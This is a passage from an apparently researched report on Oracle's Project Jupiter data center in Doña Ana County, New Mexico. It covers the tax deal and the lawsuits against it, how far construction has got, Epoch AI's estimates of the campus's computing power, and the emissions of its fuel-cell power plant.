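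The county would probably never have collected the full $241 million. Part of the tax rate repays fixed debts, such as school bonds, and that part would fall once such a large taxpayer shared the cost. Buildings also lose value as they age.

Including equipment, however, would lower the figure. The state's 5 percent covers only real estate, but New Mexico also taxes business equipment that the owner depreciates for federal income tax, so the servers would add to the bill without the exemption. If the campus held $29 billion of equipment at a time, with an average taxable value of half its cost, the extra tax at the same rate would be about $166 million a year. The $12 million would then be about 3 percent of the ordinary bill.

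WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026) puts the total over thirty years in the billions. For the real estate alone, the county and other local bodies would give up about $6.9 billion at today's rates, after subtracting the developers' payments.

### Sales tax and the water money

The exemption on equipment purchases may be worth even more. The combined state and local rate of the gross receipts tax, New Mexico's version of a sales tax, is 6.4975 percent at Santa Teresa. At that rate, tax on $144 billion of equipment would come to about $9.4 billion over thirty years. The state would have received about three-quarters of it.

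Construction work does not get this exemption. The developers pay gross receipts tax on it, and then receive a refund under the Local Economic Development Act, a state law that lets local governments subsidize businesses. The state's presentation uses an example of $17 billion in construction:

| | State | County | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the developers pay | $828.8 million | $275.8 million | $1,104.6 million |
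| Refund to the developers | $414.4 million | $63.8 million | $478.1 million |
| Tax that remains | $414.4 million | $212.1 million | $626.5 million |

The county refunds a smaller share than the state because it has already dedicated some of its tax to particular purposes and does not refund that part. The remaining $626.5 million is very likely the source of the "over $600 million" in Pitcock's January post. That amount depends on the developers spending $17 billion on construction.

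The developers' $50 million for water and wastewater projects in southern Doña Ana County comes out of this refund. Under their agreement with the county, the first $50 million of the refund goes back to the county. The county must award $10 million of that in water quality grants to other organizations, and can choose the projects for the rest. The developers are therefore giving up part of a refund of taxes they had already paid. Without any refund, the state and county would have kept all $478 million.

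### Was $12 million a year a good price?

The developers first offered $300 million over thirty years, or $10 million a year. By the September vote, they had raised the offer to $360 million, or $12 million a year. The $360 million is the total of the annual payments, though some accounts list the two figures as separate benefits. The annual payment stays the same for all thirty years, so if prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the last payment will buy about half as much as the first.

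In its presentation, the state calculated that the county would gain $358 million over thirty years by comparing the payments with the $55,427 a year from bare land. That comparison is right if the developers would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If they would have built at Santa Teresa anyway and paid full tax, the county lost more than $200 million a year.

The developers said they would leave without the tax break. The Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), a lawsuit over the approval, quotes their application, which called the location "competitive" and "contingent on securing the necessary IRB package". This was plausible, because other states and counties were also offering tax breaks to attract data centers. But full property tax would hardly have ruined the project, since $241 million is less than 1 percent of the roughly $27 billion a year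 that Oracle might earn from the campus.

Counting only property tax, the county gained from the deal only if the chance of the campus coming anyway and paying in full was less than about 5 percent. Jobs and construction taxes raise that threshold somewhat, since the county would have risked losing them too. But the county could also have asked for more money. The developers had already raised their offer by a fifth within weeks, so it seems unlikely that $12 million was the most they would have paid.

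### Why the commissioners said yes

The commissioners approved the sales tax refund alongside the bond on September 19, 2025, also by 4–1. On October 14 they voted 4–1 to reduce building permit fees as well.

Supporters mostly talked about money and jobs. Manuel Sanchez, now the commission's chair, told WNYC that the county had "never had that type of money". He did not expect the payments to fund everything, but thought they would let the county do more for residents than it ever had. One in four children in the county lives in poverty, and its 40 colonias, informal settlements along the border, need paved roads and sewers. The payments of $10.8 million a year are a lot of money for such a county, even though they are a small share of the tax forgone.

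Supporters also had a precedent in Los Lunas, a village south of Albuquerque where Meta broke ground on a data center in 2015. According to the state's presentation, the village's population grew 20 percent over the decade, and its yearly gross receipts tax revenue rose from $11 million to $40 million. A representative of the Laborers' Union, quoted in KVIA's *Doña Ana County Commissioners approve Borderplex IRBs amid public outcry*, said that workers there had started careers and completed apprenticeships. But Los Lunas is close to Albuquerque, the state's largest city, so Meta probably did not cause all of the growth.

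Chaparro, the only commissioner to vote against the bond, objected mainly that she had too little time to consult her constituents properly, and she asked for a 30-day delay. At the September hearing, she also said that missing documents left her without "a complete picture on which to ask further questions".

Some people who wanted the campus still disliked the process. Edward Ogaz, a chile grower and president of the New Mexico Chile Association, told WNYC that the project would greatly boost the economy but called the county's hurried presentation of it "a fiasco". The developers added to the problems. Jose Ibarra spoke in favor at the August meeting as a Sunland Park resident without mentioning that he worked for BorderPlex. Later in the meeting, he joined Napier at the podium as a company representative.

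The secrecy continued after the vote, because commissioners had approved drafts and left Christopher Schaljo-Hernandez, then the chair, to settle the final wording of about a dozen agreements in private. The New Mexico Foundation for Open Government, a watchdog group, told the county in November 2025 that this violated the state's Open Meetings Act. Cari Neill replied for the county that the ordinances were final and only the attached agreements had been drafts. That defense is weak because the agreements contained the payments and promises that residents most wanted to see.

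### The lawsuits

The most important case is a petition that Empowerment Congress, a community nonprofit, filed on October 17, 2025, with residents José Saldaña Jr. of Sunland Park and Vivian Fuller of Santa Teresa. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center represents them. The petitioners want the court to cancel all three ordinances, which cover the bond, the sales tax refund and the lower permit fees.

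Their argument against the bond comes from the county's own code. The county may issue industrial revenue bonds only after it is "fully informed" about the applicant and its plans. It must weigh four things:

- how many jobs the project will create or preserve
- how the tax base would grow with the bonds, compared with growth without them
- how far the project will strengthen the county as a center of commerce
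- how it will improve structures and sites and provide for public health, safety and welfare

The petitioners argue that the application was too incomplete for anyone to weigh these properly. It identified the companies behind it only as "Entity A", "Entity B" and "Entity C".

The petitioners separately challenge the tax refund. The Local Economic Development Act covers businesses such as manufacturers, warehouses and retailers, but generally not businesses that supply services. The petitioners say that a data center supplies services and so does not qualify, and that the companies never filed a separate application for the refund. This challenge could succeed even if the judge decides that commissioners knew enough about the bond.

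The county called the suit "an improper attempt to use the courts to halt legislation they dislike", according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Judge: Project Jupiter lawsuit to proceed*. It also argued that the ordinances had not injured anyone. Its attorney, Randy Autio, said voters could settle any complaint about the decision in an election. In spring 2026, Judge Jennifer DeLaney refused to dismiss the case and ordered the county to produce its full record of the decision. She also refused to suspend the tax deal while the case proceeds and let two of the project companies join the case.

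Opponents and watchdogs have brought three other suits. KANW's *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit* (2026) gave their status in late June:

| Who sued | Complaint | Status in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico Environmental Law Center | Commissioners met behind closed doors on September 19 without properly saying why | Pending |
| Derrick Pacheco, a Las Cruces resident | Commissioners approved the bonds before the planning commission voted on the zoning | Dismissed on June 23, with permission to refile |
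| New Mexico Foundation for Open Government | The county wrongly withheld emails about the project | Newly filed |

The main petition was also still pending. Judge James Foy dismissed Pacheco's case for the second time and told him to "get a lawyer". Pacheco has used OpenAI's ChatGPT to help write it. In the records case, the foundation says the county withheld the emails under an exemption for plans that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. It is hard to see how that exemption covers ordinary correspondence about a data center.

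If the petitioners win the main case, the project could lose its tax exemption and owe ordinary property tax, but the ruling would not directly stop construction. The county and schools might receive much more money, but the agreements that contain the developers' promises could also become invalid. The commissioners could also vote again, this time with a complete application.

### Can the county enforce the promises?

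Before the September vote, many of the developers' promises were not in any binding document that the public had seen. Sanchez pushed to have them written into the leases, and largely succeeded. Apart from the yearly payment, the leases authorized that month included:

- a closed-loop cooling system and a daily cap on water use
- a pledge that the project would not affect other customers' power costs or reliability
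- 750 full-time and 50 part-time jobs within three years of opening, as an intention, with salaries of $75,000 to $100,000
- health insurance for employees, with the companies paying at least half of the premiums
- $6.9 million in donations

More than half of the donated money, $4 million, is for job training and a public safety facility. Another $1.5 million is for a Boys and Girls Club in Las Cruces, and $1 million is to protect wildlife habitats. The developers also pledged $250,000 to study a desalination plant and $150,000 for public transportation to Santa Teresa.

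An "intention" to hire 750 people is much easier to escape than a fixed payment. A columnist for KRWG (2025) warned more broadly that the county can enforce each contract only against the company that signed it. If that company goes bankrupt, the county has no claim on its wealthy owners.

Undoing the deal, the penalty Muirhead described, could cost the project more than $200 million a year in property tax, and a new owner after a bankruptcy would presumably want the exemption too. But this penalty is poorly suited to punishing a late report or a missed hiring target, and using it would put the county's own $12 million a year at risk. The county must also approve building permits before each phase of construction, which gives it a smaller but more practical power.

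The county began asking questions in April 2026, after news reports that the power plant might not use closed-loop cooling. In *A Resolution Regarding Communication on Project Jupiter* (Doña Ana County, 2026), commissioners directed the county manager to find out what had changed since they approved the bonds. Neill told KRWG that the county lacked enough information to say whether the new plans were consistent with the bond agreement. In June, the county's economic development director said the project had failed to submit quarterly job reports and environmental assessments that the county had requested (Salas, 2026, *Project Jupiter 'out of compliance' says Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*).

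The dispute became more serious in October, when Oracle proposed connecting the campus to El Paso Electric, although the developers had committed to generating their own power. On October 27, commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a formal notice of a potential breach (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*). Sanchez, one of the project's strongest supporters, made the motion (Bly, 2026, *Doña Ana commissioners discuss potential breach in agreement with Project Jupiter*).

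Oracle responded by offering more money in a new community benefits agreement, which it presented to the commissioners. *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (Salas, 2026) described the agreement on December 1. By December 5, Oracle was offering $592 million in additional benefits, and the county was considering changes that would allow the grid connection, according to *Oracle offers $592 million in new benefits* (Willis, 2026).

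The new offer is larger than the $360 million that the county accepted for the entire tax exemption, although the two amounts are directly comparable only if Oracle would pay in cash over a similar period. The county is also in a stronger bargaining position than it was in September 2025, when the developers could still threaten to build elsewhere. They now have buildings at Santa Teresa that need electricity.

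## What is being built, how much computing will it hold, and how far has construction got?

STACK is building four very large data center buildings at Santa Teresa, along with cooling plants and a site for the campus's power plant. Epoch AI expects the finished campus to hold as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2028. In early December 2026, the buildings were still under construction and held no computing power. A 2028 completion date looks more realistic for the first building than for all four.

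### The layout of the campus

Figures for the size of the campus range from 600 to 1,400 acres. Oracle gave 1,400 in 2025, and the state's presentation to legislators listed 1,200. In October 2026, Mahesh Thiagarajan, head of Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, said on a press tour that the entire campus was about 700 acres (Casillas, 2026, *ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site*). That is close to the 789 acres that an environmental consultant surveyed for the builders, Clayco and Kiewit, before work began. The builders expected to disturb 600 acres, according to Paterson's *The Santa Teresa Data Center*. The larger figures probably cover all the land the developers control, while the smaller ones cover only the part they are building on.

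Satellite images from June 2026 showed the four main buildings under construction among several other graded pads. They also showed a large solar array, water storage basins and two cleared areas on the western side, which Epoch AI thinks are probably for power generation. Workers assemble the cooling plants from ready-made units. Oracle expects the 2.45 GW power plant to contain 7,000 fuel cells.

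The developers originally planned two gas turbine plants, called the East and West Microgrids, but the fuel cells on the main campus would replace both. Workers were still moving earth and pumping water at the West Microgrid site in late August, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter site work continues despite high court's pause on permits*. It is unclear why, and Colin Cox, an attorney for the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, did not know either.

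### How much computing

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the campus will have 1,750 MW of IT power and 5.1 million H100-equivalents of computing, at a capital cost of $66.3 billion. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch puts at about 2,000 trillion simple operations a second. The campus would contain far fewer than 5.1 million chips, because a newer chip does the work of several H100s.

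Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images. They then collect details from the images, permits and company statements, and use models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost, as they explain in their *Methodology*.

Cooling equipment is one of the best clues to how much power a finished data center can use, because the number and size of the fans outside give a fair estimate. The researchers warn that this estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn, according to TechSpot's *New map reveals true scale*.

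Epoch could not do this at Santa Teresa, where it lists the type of cooling as unknown. It names satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip efficiency as the sources for its estimate. The power estimate seems to come mostly from the planned power plant. Epoch puts total power at 20 to 50 percent above IT power across the data centers it tracks. Dividing 2,450 MW by 1.4, which allows 40 percent for cooling and losses, gives exactly 1,750 MW. Cleanview also quotes an Epoch estimate of 2.2 GW for the campus, which matches the 2,210 MW of turbines in the developers' earlier plan. If this reading is right, Epoch's figure is an estimate of how many computers the power plant could run, not how many will fit in the buildings or how many Oracle has ordered.

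Epoch's entries for three other sites help show where the rest of the projection comes from: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026); *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, about a campus in the United Arab Emirates; and *Google Omaha* (2026), about a Nebraska data center that Google already runs. The amounts per megawatt below come from dividing one Epoch figure by another.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Cost | Cost per MW |
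|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, late 2028 | 1,750 MW | 5,104,000 | 2,900 | $66.3 billion | $37.9 million |
| Stargate UAE, projected | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | 2,000 | $37.9 billion | $37.9 million |
| Stargate Abilene, March 2026 | 421 MW | 509,000 | 1,200 | $15.9 billion | $37.8 million |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | $9.0 billion | $38.0 million |

Epoch's cost per megawatt is practically the same everywhere, from a Google site in Nebraska to a campus in the Gulf, so Epoch apparently multiplied IT power by a standard rate of about $38 million per megawatt. That is a sensible way to get a rough figure, but the $66.3 billion therefore doesn't reflect anything specific to Santa Teresa, such as the price of 7,000 fuel cells.

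Epoch assumes that Project Jupiter will get about 2.4 times as much computing from each megawatt as Abilene did in March 2026, because Oracle will fill it with newer chips. With chips like Abilene's, the same 1,750 MW would power only about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Chips will probably improve a lot by 2028, but more than half of the projected computing depends on that improvement.

### How far off the estimate could be

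The planned power plant could support about 2,040 MW of IT power if cooling and losses add 20 percent to the IT load, or about 1,630 MW if they add 50 percent. This range is fairly narrow because it assumes that the campus can use all 2.45 GW at once.

That may be too generous, because a campus without a grid connection needs spare generators for repairs and breakdowns. At Stargate's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which also makes its own power, the developer ordered engines that can generate 2.58 GW, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* put the campus at 1.4 GW. Either the campus has grown since then or much of its power plant is a reserve. If Project Jupiter needed a reserve in the same proportion, its buildings could draw only about 1.3 GW, and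 its IT power would be lower. Fuel cells come in many small units, so they should need less of a reserve than large turbines.

Epoch has also had little to look at, with only two high-resolution images listed on its page for the campus, which was last updated on July 31, 2026. Its estimates can disagree even for a campus that is already running. Its Abilene page gives 421 MW for March 2026, but its survey *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), updated in late April, put Abilene at about 0.3 GW. Outsiders also can't easily check Epoch's readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its methodology but does not explain how to analyze the images.

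1,750 MW is a reasonable estimate of what the campus could hold if the developers build the whole power plant and need little of it as a reserve. The 5.1 million figure is much less certain because it also depends on chips that Oracle has not yet installed.

### $66 billion and $165 billion

Epoch's $66.3 billion, which covers building the campus and filling it with computers once, is about 40 percent of the developers' thirty-year total.

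Subtracting the state's figure of $21 billion for real estate from Epoch's cost estimate leaves about $45 billion for the first set of equipment. At that price, the $144 billion the state listed for equipment would buy roughly three sets over thirty years, so each would have to last nine or ten years. That is a long time to keep AI chips, and longer than the six years estimated earlier from the developers' figures. If Epoch is right about the cost, Oracle will have to replace its computers less often than that earlier estimate, pay less for later sets, or spend more than $165 billion in total.

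The developers' plan for the first five years was also smaller, at about $50 billion. At Epoch's standard rate, that pays for around 1,320 MW, or three-quarters of the projected IT power. They made the plan in 2025, when the power plant was somewhat smaller. They may also have expected to spread the work over more than five years, or to pay less per megawatt than Epoch assumes.

### Compared with other AI data centers

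With 1,750 MW of IT power, Project Jupiter would be very large by 2026 standards. Epoch AI's directory covers 99 AI data centers with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, and Project Jupiter would equal 11 percent of that. The largest sites listed have more than 1,000 MW. Those sites are still growing, and companies are building others, so Project Jupiter may not be the world's largest when it opens.

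*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the time Epoch launched the database. Project Jupiter's 5.1 million would be about a third of that, but the share will be much lower in 2028 because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly.

The campus accounts for about a quarter of Stargate's planned capacity. In April, Epoch counted over 9 GW across the seven American sites. Each building at Santa Teresa would have about 440 MW of IT power, slightly more than the whole Abilene campus had in March.

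Several of the other sites are further along:

- **Abilene, Texas.** This is the only American Stargate campus that Oracle reports as delivering computing. By mid-November, the company had delivered 75 percent of its planned capacity, according to Oracle's *AI Data Centers*.
- **Shackelford County, Texas.** On September 4, five of the ten planned buildings had complete shells and roofs, and workers appeared to be installing cooling at three of them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.
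- **Saline Township, Michigan.** The first building was fully enclosed by mid-November, and Oracle was testing electrical systems there.
- **Port Washington, Wisconsin.** The plan is for four buildings with up to 902 MW, finished in 2028, according to Construction Owners' *$15B Vantage data center breaks ground in Port Washington*. Two were about half roofed in the image described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

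Oracle's September 2025 fact sheet included a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene, but OpenAI later pulled out of it. Epoch AI cites this as evidence that Stargate's plans can change even after construction begins.

### The construction record

On September 18, 2025, the day before the county commissioners' final vote, Clayco and Kiewit notified the federal Environmental Protection Agency that they would begin work at Santa Teresa on October 1. They needed a permit to control rainwater running off the building site, and it took effect on October 2. A builder can file such a notice as a precaution, but it is further evidence that the developers had already settled on the site.

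Satellite images showed land being cleared in October 2025. By February 6, 2026, workers had begun the foundations of two of the main buildings, which Epoch calls B and D, and had started on the cooling plants. The Albuquerque Journal reported that work appeared to continue around the clock that winter. Oracle told the newspaper only that it had "made great progress".

In April, seven months into the project, Cleanview saw only foundations in satellite images, with no structures or generating equipment. Oracle announced the same month that construction was on schedule, but it had not published a schedule to compare with this progress.

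Construction sped up over the summer. By late June, Epoch could see structural work on the main buildings, but no finished roofs or working cooling equipment. In late August, a reporter for Searchlight New Mexico watched cranes lift steel beams onto buildings that already rose well above the ground. The construction workforce grew from 2,105 at the end of June to about 4,400 in mid-October.

Oracle took local journalists around the site on October 13. Their bus stopped first at the area for the fuel cells and then at a yard where workers were preparing equipment. At the last stop, the journalists saw one of the cooling plants from a distance and went inside one of the data center buildings, which was still under construction.

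In mid-November, Oracle's aerial photographs still showed the campus as a construction site. On the same web page, Oracle listed specific milestones for Abilene and Saline Township, but for Doña Ana County it mentioned only the plan to use fuel cells. The buildings had no power, and they probably hadn't reached a milestone worth advertising, such as a first complete shell.

### Slower than Abilene

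Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, finished its first building shell six months after land clearing began. According to Cleanview, it opened the first 200 MW phase 15 months after breaking ground, with crews working 24 hours a day. OpenAI was using the site less than a year after construction started, according to Oracle's fact sheet, so some computers were probably running before the full phase was complete.

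Project Jupiter had only foundations at six months. It will reach 15 months around the end of December 2026, and work on the power plant had not started by mid-October.

The comparison is a little unfair to STACK. Each building at Santa Teresa should hold about four times as much computing equipment, measured by power, as one at Abilene, so its shell takes longer to build. Abilene also had more workers, with over 6,400 on site every day in September 2025.

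The more important difference is how the sites get electricity. Abilene is connected to the Texas grid, and Crusoe avoided a seven-year wait for large gas turbines by buying smaller ones originally designed for aircraft. At Santa Teresa, the developers chose not to use the grid, then redesigned the power plant seven months into construction, so they had to apply for a new air permit.

Even Abilene has run late. Oracle expected all eight buildings to be complete in mid-2026, but in November it was promising the last 25% of the capacity "in the subsequent quarters". Epoch's March estimate of 421 MW seems to cover half of the buildings. If so, the whole campus will have around 840 MW, less than half of what Project Jupiter would have to bring into service.

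### When will it open?

Oracle has not given a public opening date. In September 2025 it promised an update on timing "soon", but its web page still had no date fourteen months later. The clearest indication came in July, when Oracle said in *Project Jupiter building New Mexico's workforce for the long term* (2026) that it expected to begin hiring permanent staff in 2027, once construction had advanced far enough to need them. That would be consistent with the first building opening in late 2027 or 2028.

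Other sources give dates from 2026 to the end of 2028. The earliest come from industry directories. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* gives 2026 as the planned year for the first building, and Cleanview's *Stargate*, a May 2026 listing, gave the same year for the entire campus. By August, Cleanview had a separate listing for the first building, *Stargate Jupiter*, that gave 2028.

| Source | Date | What it covers |
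|---|---|---|
| Baxtel | 2026 | First building |
| Cleanview, May 2026 listing | 2026 | Whole campus |
| Cleanview, project profile | Mid-2027 at the earliest | First buildings |
| Clayco and Kiewit | December 31, 2027 | End of construction under the stormwater permit |
| Cleanview, August 2026 listing | 2028 | First building |
| Wheatley | 2028 | Oracle's planned opening |
| Albuquerque Journal | Through 2028 | Construction period |
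| Epoch AI | December 31, 2028 | Whole campus |

Some of the dates don't really conflict, because a first building can open in 2027 or 2028 while workers finish the others. The 2026 dates were wrong, because a campus that had only foundations in April was not going to be running by December.

The builders estimate that they will finish disturbing the soil at the end of 2027, a date that matters for a stormwater permit but is a poor guide to when the computers will work. Epoch added a year to this date to be more conservative, given the state of the site. The extra year is a judgment, not the result of a detailed construction schedule. It puts completion at the end of 2028, 39 months after work began. The data centers that Epoch tracks have taken between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI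 data centers* (2026), so the estimate is already near the slow end of that range. At the slowest pace, Project Jupiter would start operating in spring 2029.

Epoch last updated its page before several of the recent setbacks to the power supply. In August the gas pipeline was delayed to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*) from an earlier date of August 15, 2026 (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline*). The air permit has also been delayed further.

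For now, STACK can keep working on the buildings and cooling plants without a permanent power supply. But if the first building is ready in 2027, its opening date will depend on when electricity arrives. To meet Epoch's date for the whole campus, the developers would have to get their permit, build one of the largest fuel cell plants in the world and install 1,750 MW of computers in about two years. Abilene took longer than that to reach three-quarters of a much smaller total, so the campus seems more likely to open partly in 2028 and fully in 2029 or later.

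## How will fuel cells power the campus, and what will they emit?

Oracle plans to run the campus on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer. The cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it, so they would emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, than the gas turbines in the developers' first plan. They would still emit millions of tons of carbon dioxide. In their April 2026 application, the developers put greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, and by October they had lowered the figure to 5.7 million in two revisions.

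### Why the campus makes its own power

El Paso Electric, the local utility, is too small to take on a customer of this size easily. *Issues with Air Permit*, Wallack's public comment to the state, puts the utility's entire grid at about 2,900 MW. The fuel cell plant alone would be about 85 percent as big. To serve the campus, El Paso Electric would have to build power plants and transmission lines, which takes years, and its other customers could end up paying for some of them. The developers instead chose a microgrid, a local power system that supplies the campus directly and can run without the public grid.

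Oracle's March blog post *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (2026) repeated the company's promise to pay the campus's energy costs and argued that staying off the local grid meant no effect on residents' electricity bills. The argument is sound if the campus has no grid connection, because El Paso Electric would have nothing to build for it and no costs to pass on. But a microgrid doesn't lower anyone's bill, and the campus would still compete with other buyers for gas. At full output it would use about 0.4 percent of the gas consumed in the United States, probably too little to move the national price much.

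The argument weakened in October 2026, when Oracle proposed connecting the campus to El Paso Electric after all. If it connects, other customers' bills would depend on what the utility charges Oracle and who pays for any new lines.

### The first plan: two gas turbine plants

The developers originally planned two power plants, the East and West Microgrids, with a combined capacity of 2,210 MW and diesel generators for backup. Acoma LLC, the project company now named Yucca Growth Infrastructure, applied for a separate air permit for each plant. According to the Albuquerque Journal, the applications covered 41 simple-cycle turbines. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator and releases the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it generates about 50% more electricity from the same gas.

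Cleanview matched the equipment in the applications to two General Electric models, the 7F.05 and the 7HA. Each produces more than 200 MW, so about ten would have been enough, whereas 41 turbines would average only 54 MW each. The applications described two possible sets of turbines, which may explain the difference.

The two plants would have emitted 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the Journal reported. A plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant counts as a major source and needs a stricter permit. The larger figure was 60 pounds below that threshold. Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity told the newspaper that dividing the power supply into two projects skirted the state's rules and played down the pollution. He said he had seen the same thing in Texas, where it was common.

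Oracle defended the turbines in its March post, saying they would have advanced emission controls and continuous monitoring and would emit well below the permitted levels. Cox's suspicion was still reasonable, because both plants would have served one campus and together would have emitted almost twice the limit. However, it is normal for engineers to design a plant to stay under a threshold.

The greenhouse gas emissions in the two applications added up to more than 14 million tons a year, a number so high that climate advocates assumed it was a typo, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans*.

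### The switch to fuel cells

On April 27, 2026, Oracle announced that a single microgrid of Bloom fuel cells would replace both the turbines and the diesel generators. It cited lower emissions, negligible water use, reliable power and "community priorities". Microgrid Knowledge's *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI* expected the change to ease residents' concerns about water and air quality. ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* added that fuel cells are quieter than conventional generators.

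Oracle had been defending the turbines less than eight weeks earlier. Its March post mentioned fuel cells only as a possible addition to the turbine plants, in support of the state's 2045 climate goal. The decision probably came soon afterward. Oracle withdrew an air permit application of its own on March 19, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), which explains the draft permit for the new plant.

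Cleanview's history of the project places the switch to fuel cells right after a series of setbacks for the gas pipeline, which suggests another reason for it. But fuel cells need the same pipeline, so the setbacks explain the switch only in part. The cells do use less gas per unit of electricity than simple-cycle turbines, so the same pipeline capacity could generate more electricity.

The air permit is a more convincing reason. A single turbine plant for the whole campus would have been a major source, and splitting it into two plants exposed the developers to the charge that they were evading the rules. With fuel cells, they could put the whole campus in one application and stay well below the 250-ton threshold for every pollutant that counts toward it. Speed may also have mattered, since large turbines had waiting lists of several years and Bloom sells its cells in ready-made units.

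### How the cells make electricity

Bloom makes solid-oxide fuel cells. Each cell has a thin layer of solid ceramic between two electrodes, with fuel on one side and air on the other, and operates at 700 to 900 degrees Celsius. The process has six steps:

1. Tanks of absorbent material take sulfur out of the natural gas, because sulfur damages the cells.
2. On the fuel side, methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, reacts with steam to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen: CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂.
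3. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes negatively charged ions: O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻.
4. The ions move through the hot ceramic, which electrons cannot cross.
5. On the fuel side, the ions combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide. These reactions make water and carbon dioxide and release electrons: H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻, and CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻.
6. The electrons return to the air side through an outside circuit. Their flow is the electric current that powers the computers.

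The cell reuses some of its own heat and water to make the steam for the second step.

One fuel cell produces very little power, so Bloom stacks the cells, puts hundreds of them into each power module, and combines modules into a cabinet called an Energy Server. Most of the servers at Santa Teresa would produce 325 kilowatts and the rest 260. The plant would need at least 7,600 servers to reach its full 2,462 MW, so Oracle's figure of 7,000 "fuel cells" must refer to servers. Groups of servers would share 2,275 exhaust stacks, each at least 30 feet high. The boundary in the draft permit encloses about 300 acres of the campus, which Oracle says covers 700.

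### Why nitrogen oxides fall and carbon dioxide does not

Nitrogen oxides form mainly when nitrogen and oxygen in the air react in a very hot flame, typically above 1,500 degrees Celsius. A fuel cell runs much cooler, and the ceramic keeps most of the air's nitrogen away from the fuel. The cells emit so little that the plant would have no pollution control equipment.

The overall reaction in the fuel cells, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, is the same as for burning methane, so a given amount of gas produces as much carbon dioxide in a fuel cell as in a turbine. Fuel cells emit less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity only because they generate more electricity from the same gas. New Mexico's smoke rule treats the cells as "stationary combustion equipment" because its definition covers any fixed device that oxidizes fuel, with or without a flame.

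Once dry, the exhaust from the fuel side is about 95 percent carbon dioxide. This should make the carbon dioxide much easier to capture than in a turbine's exhaust, which is mostly nitrogen. The permit documents include no plan to capture it, and the plant would release it into the air.

### How much the plant would emit

The figures below are for the whole plant. The October figure for nitrogen oxides comes from taking 35 percent off the draft permit's limit.

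| Plan | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Greenhouse gases, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two turbine plants | 2,210 MW | 498.9 | More than 14 million |
| Fuel cells, April 2026 application | 2,462 MW | 37.2 | 10.1 million |
| Fuel cells, July 2026 draft permit | 2,462 MW | 37.2 | 8.8 million |
| Fuel cells, October 2026 proposal | Output capped, limit unpublished | About 24 | 5.7 million |

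Oracle's claim of a 92 percent cut in nitrogen oxides is correct for permitted maximums. The maximum is 498.9 tons for the turbine plants and 37.2 tons for the fuel cell plant, which is slightly larger.

*Project Jupiter unveils less polluting power plan* (2026) reports that the figure of 10.1 million tons first appeared in a newspaper legal notice, and calls it "almost a 30 percent reduction" from the turbine plan. The Environment Department's own notice gives greenhouse gases only as more than 75,000 tons, according to a copy that Blackwood, a member of the public who opposed the permit, attached to a comment.

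The 10.1 million ton figure is rather high for 2.45 GW of Bloom's cells. Running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would make about 21.5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, which works out to 0.47 tons per MWh. Bloom's data sheets have given a range of 679 to 833 pounds per MWh, or about 0.34 to 0.42 tons.

The Environment Department found that the reason was a 15 percent safety factor, which the applicant had added to its calculated 8,820,970 tons. The department rejected the addition because the original figure was already large, and told the company to recalculate emissions every year from actual operation. Without the safety factor, the rate is 0.41 tons per MWh, near the top of Bloom's range.

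The next table compares this with ordinary gas plants. The two turbine rates are based on 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of gas, and efficiencies of 36 percent for a simple-cycle turbine and 55 percent for a new combined-cycle plant.

| Source of electricity | Tons of carbon dioxide per MWh |
|---|---|
| Simple-cycle gas turbine | 0.55 |
| Fuel cells, April application | 0.47 |
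| Fuel cells, draft permit | 0.41 |
| Bloom's published range | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | 0.36 |

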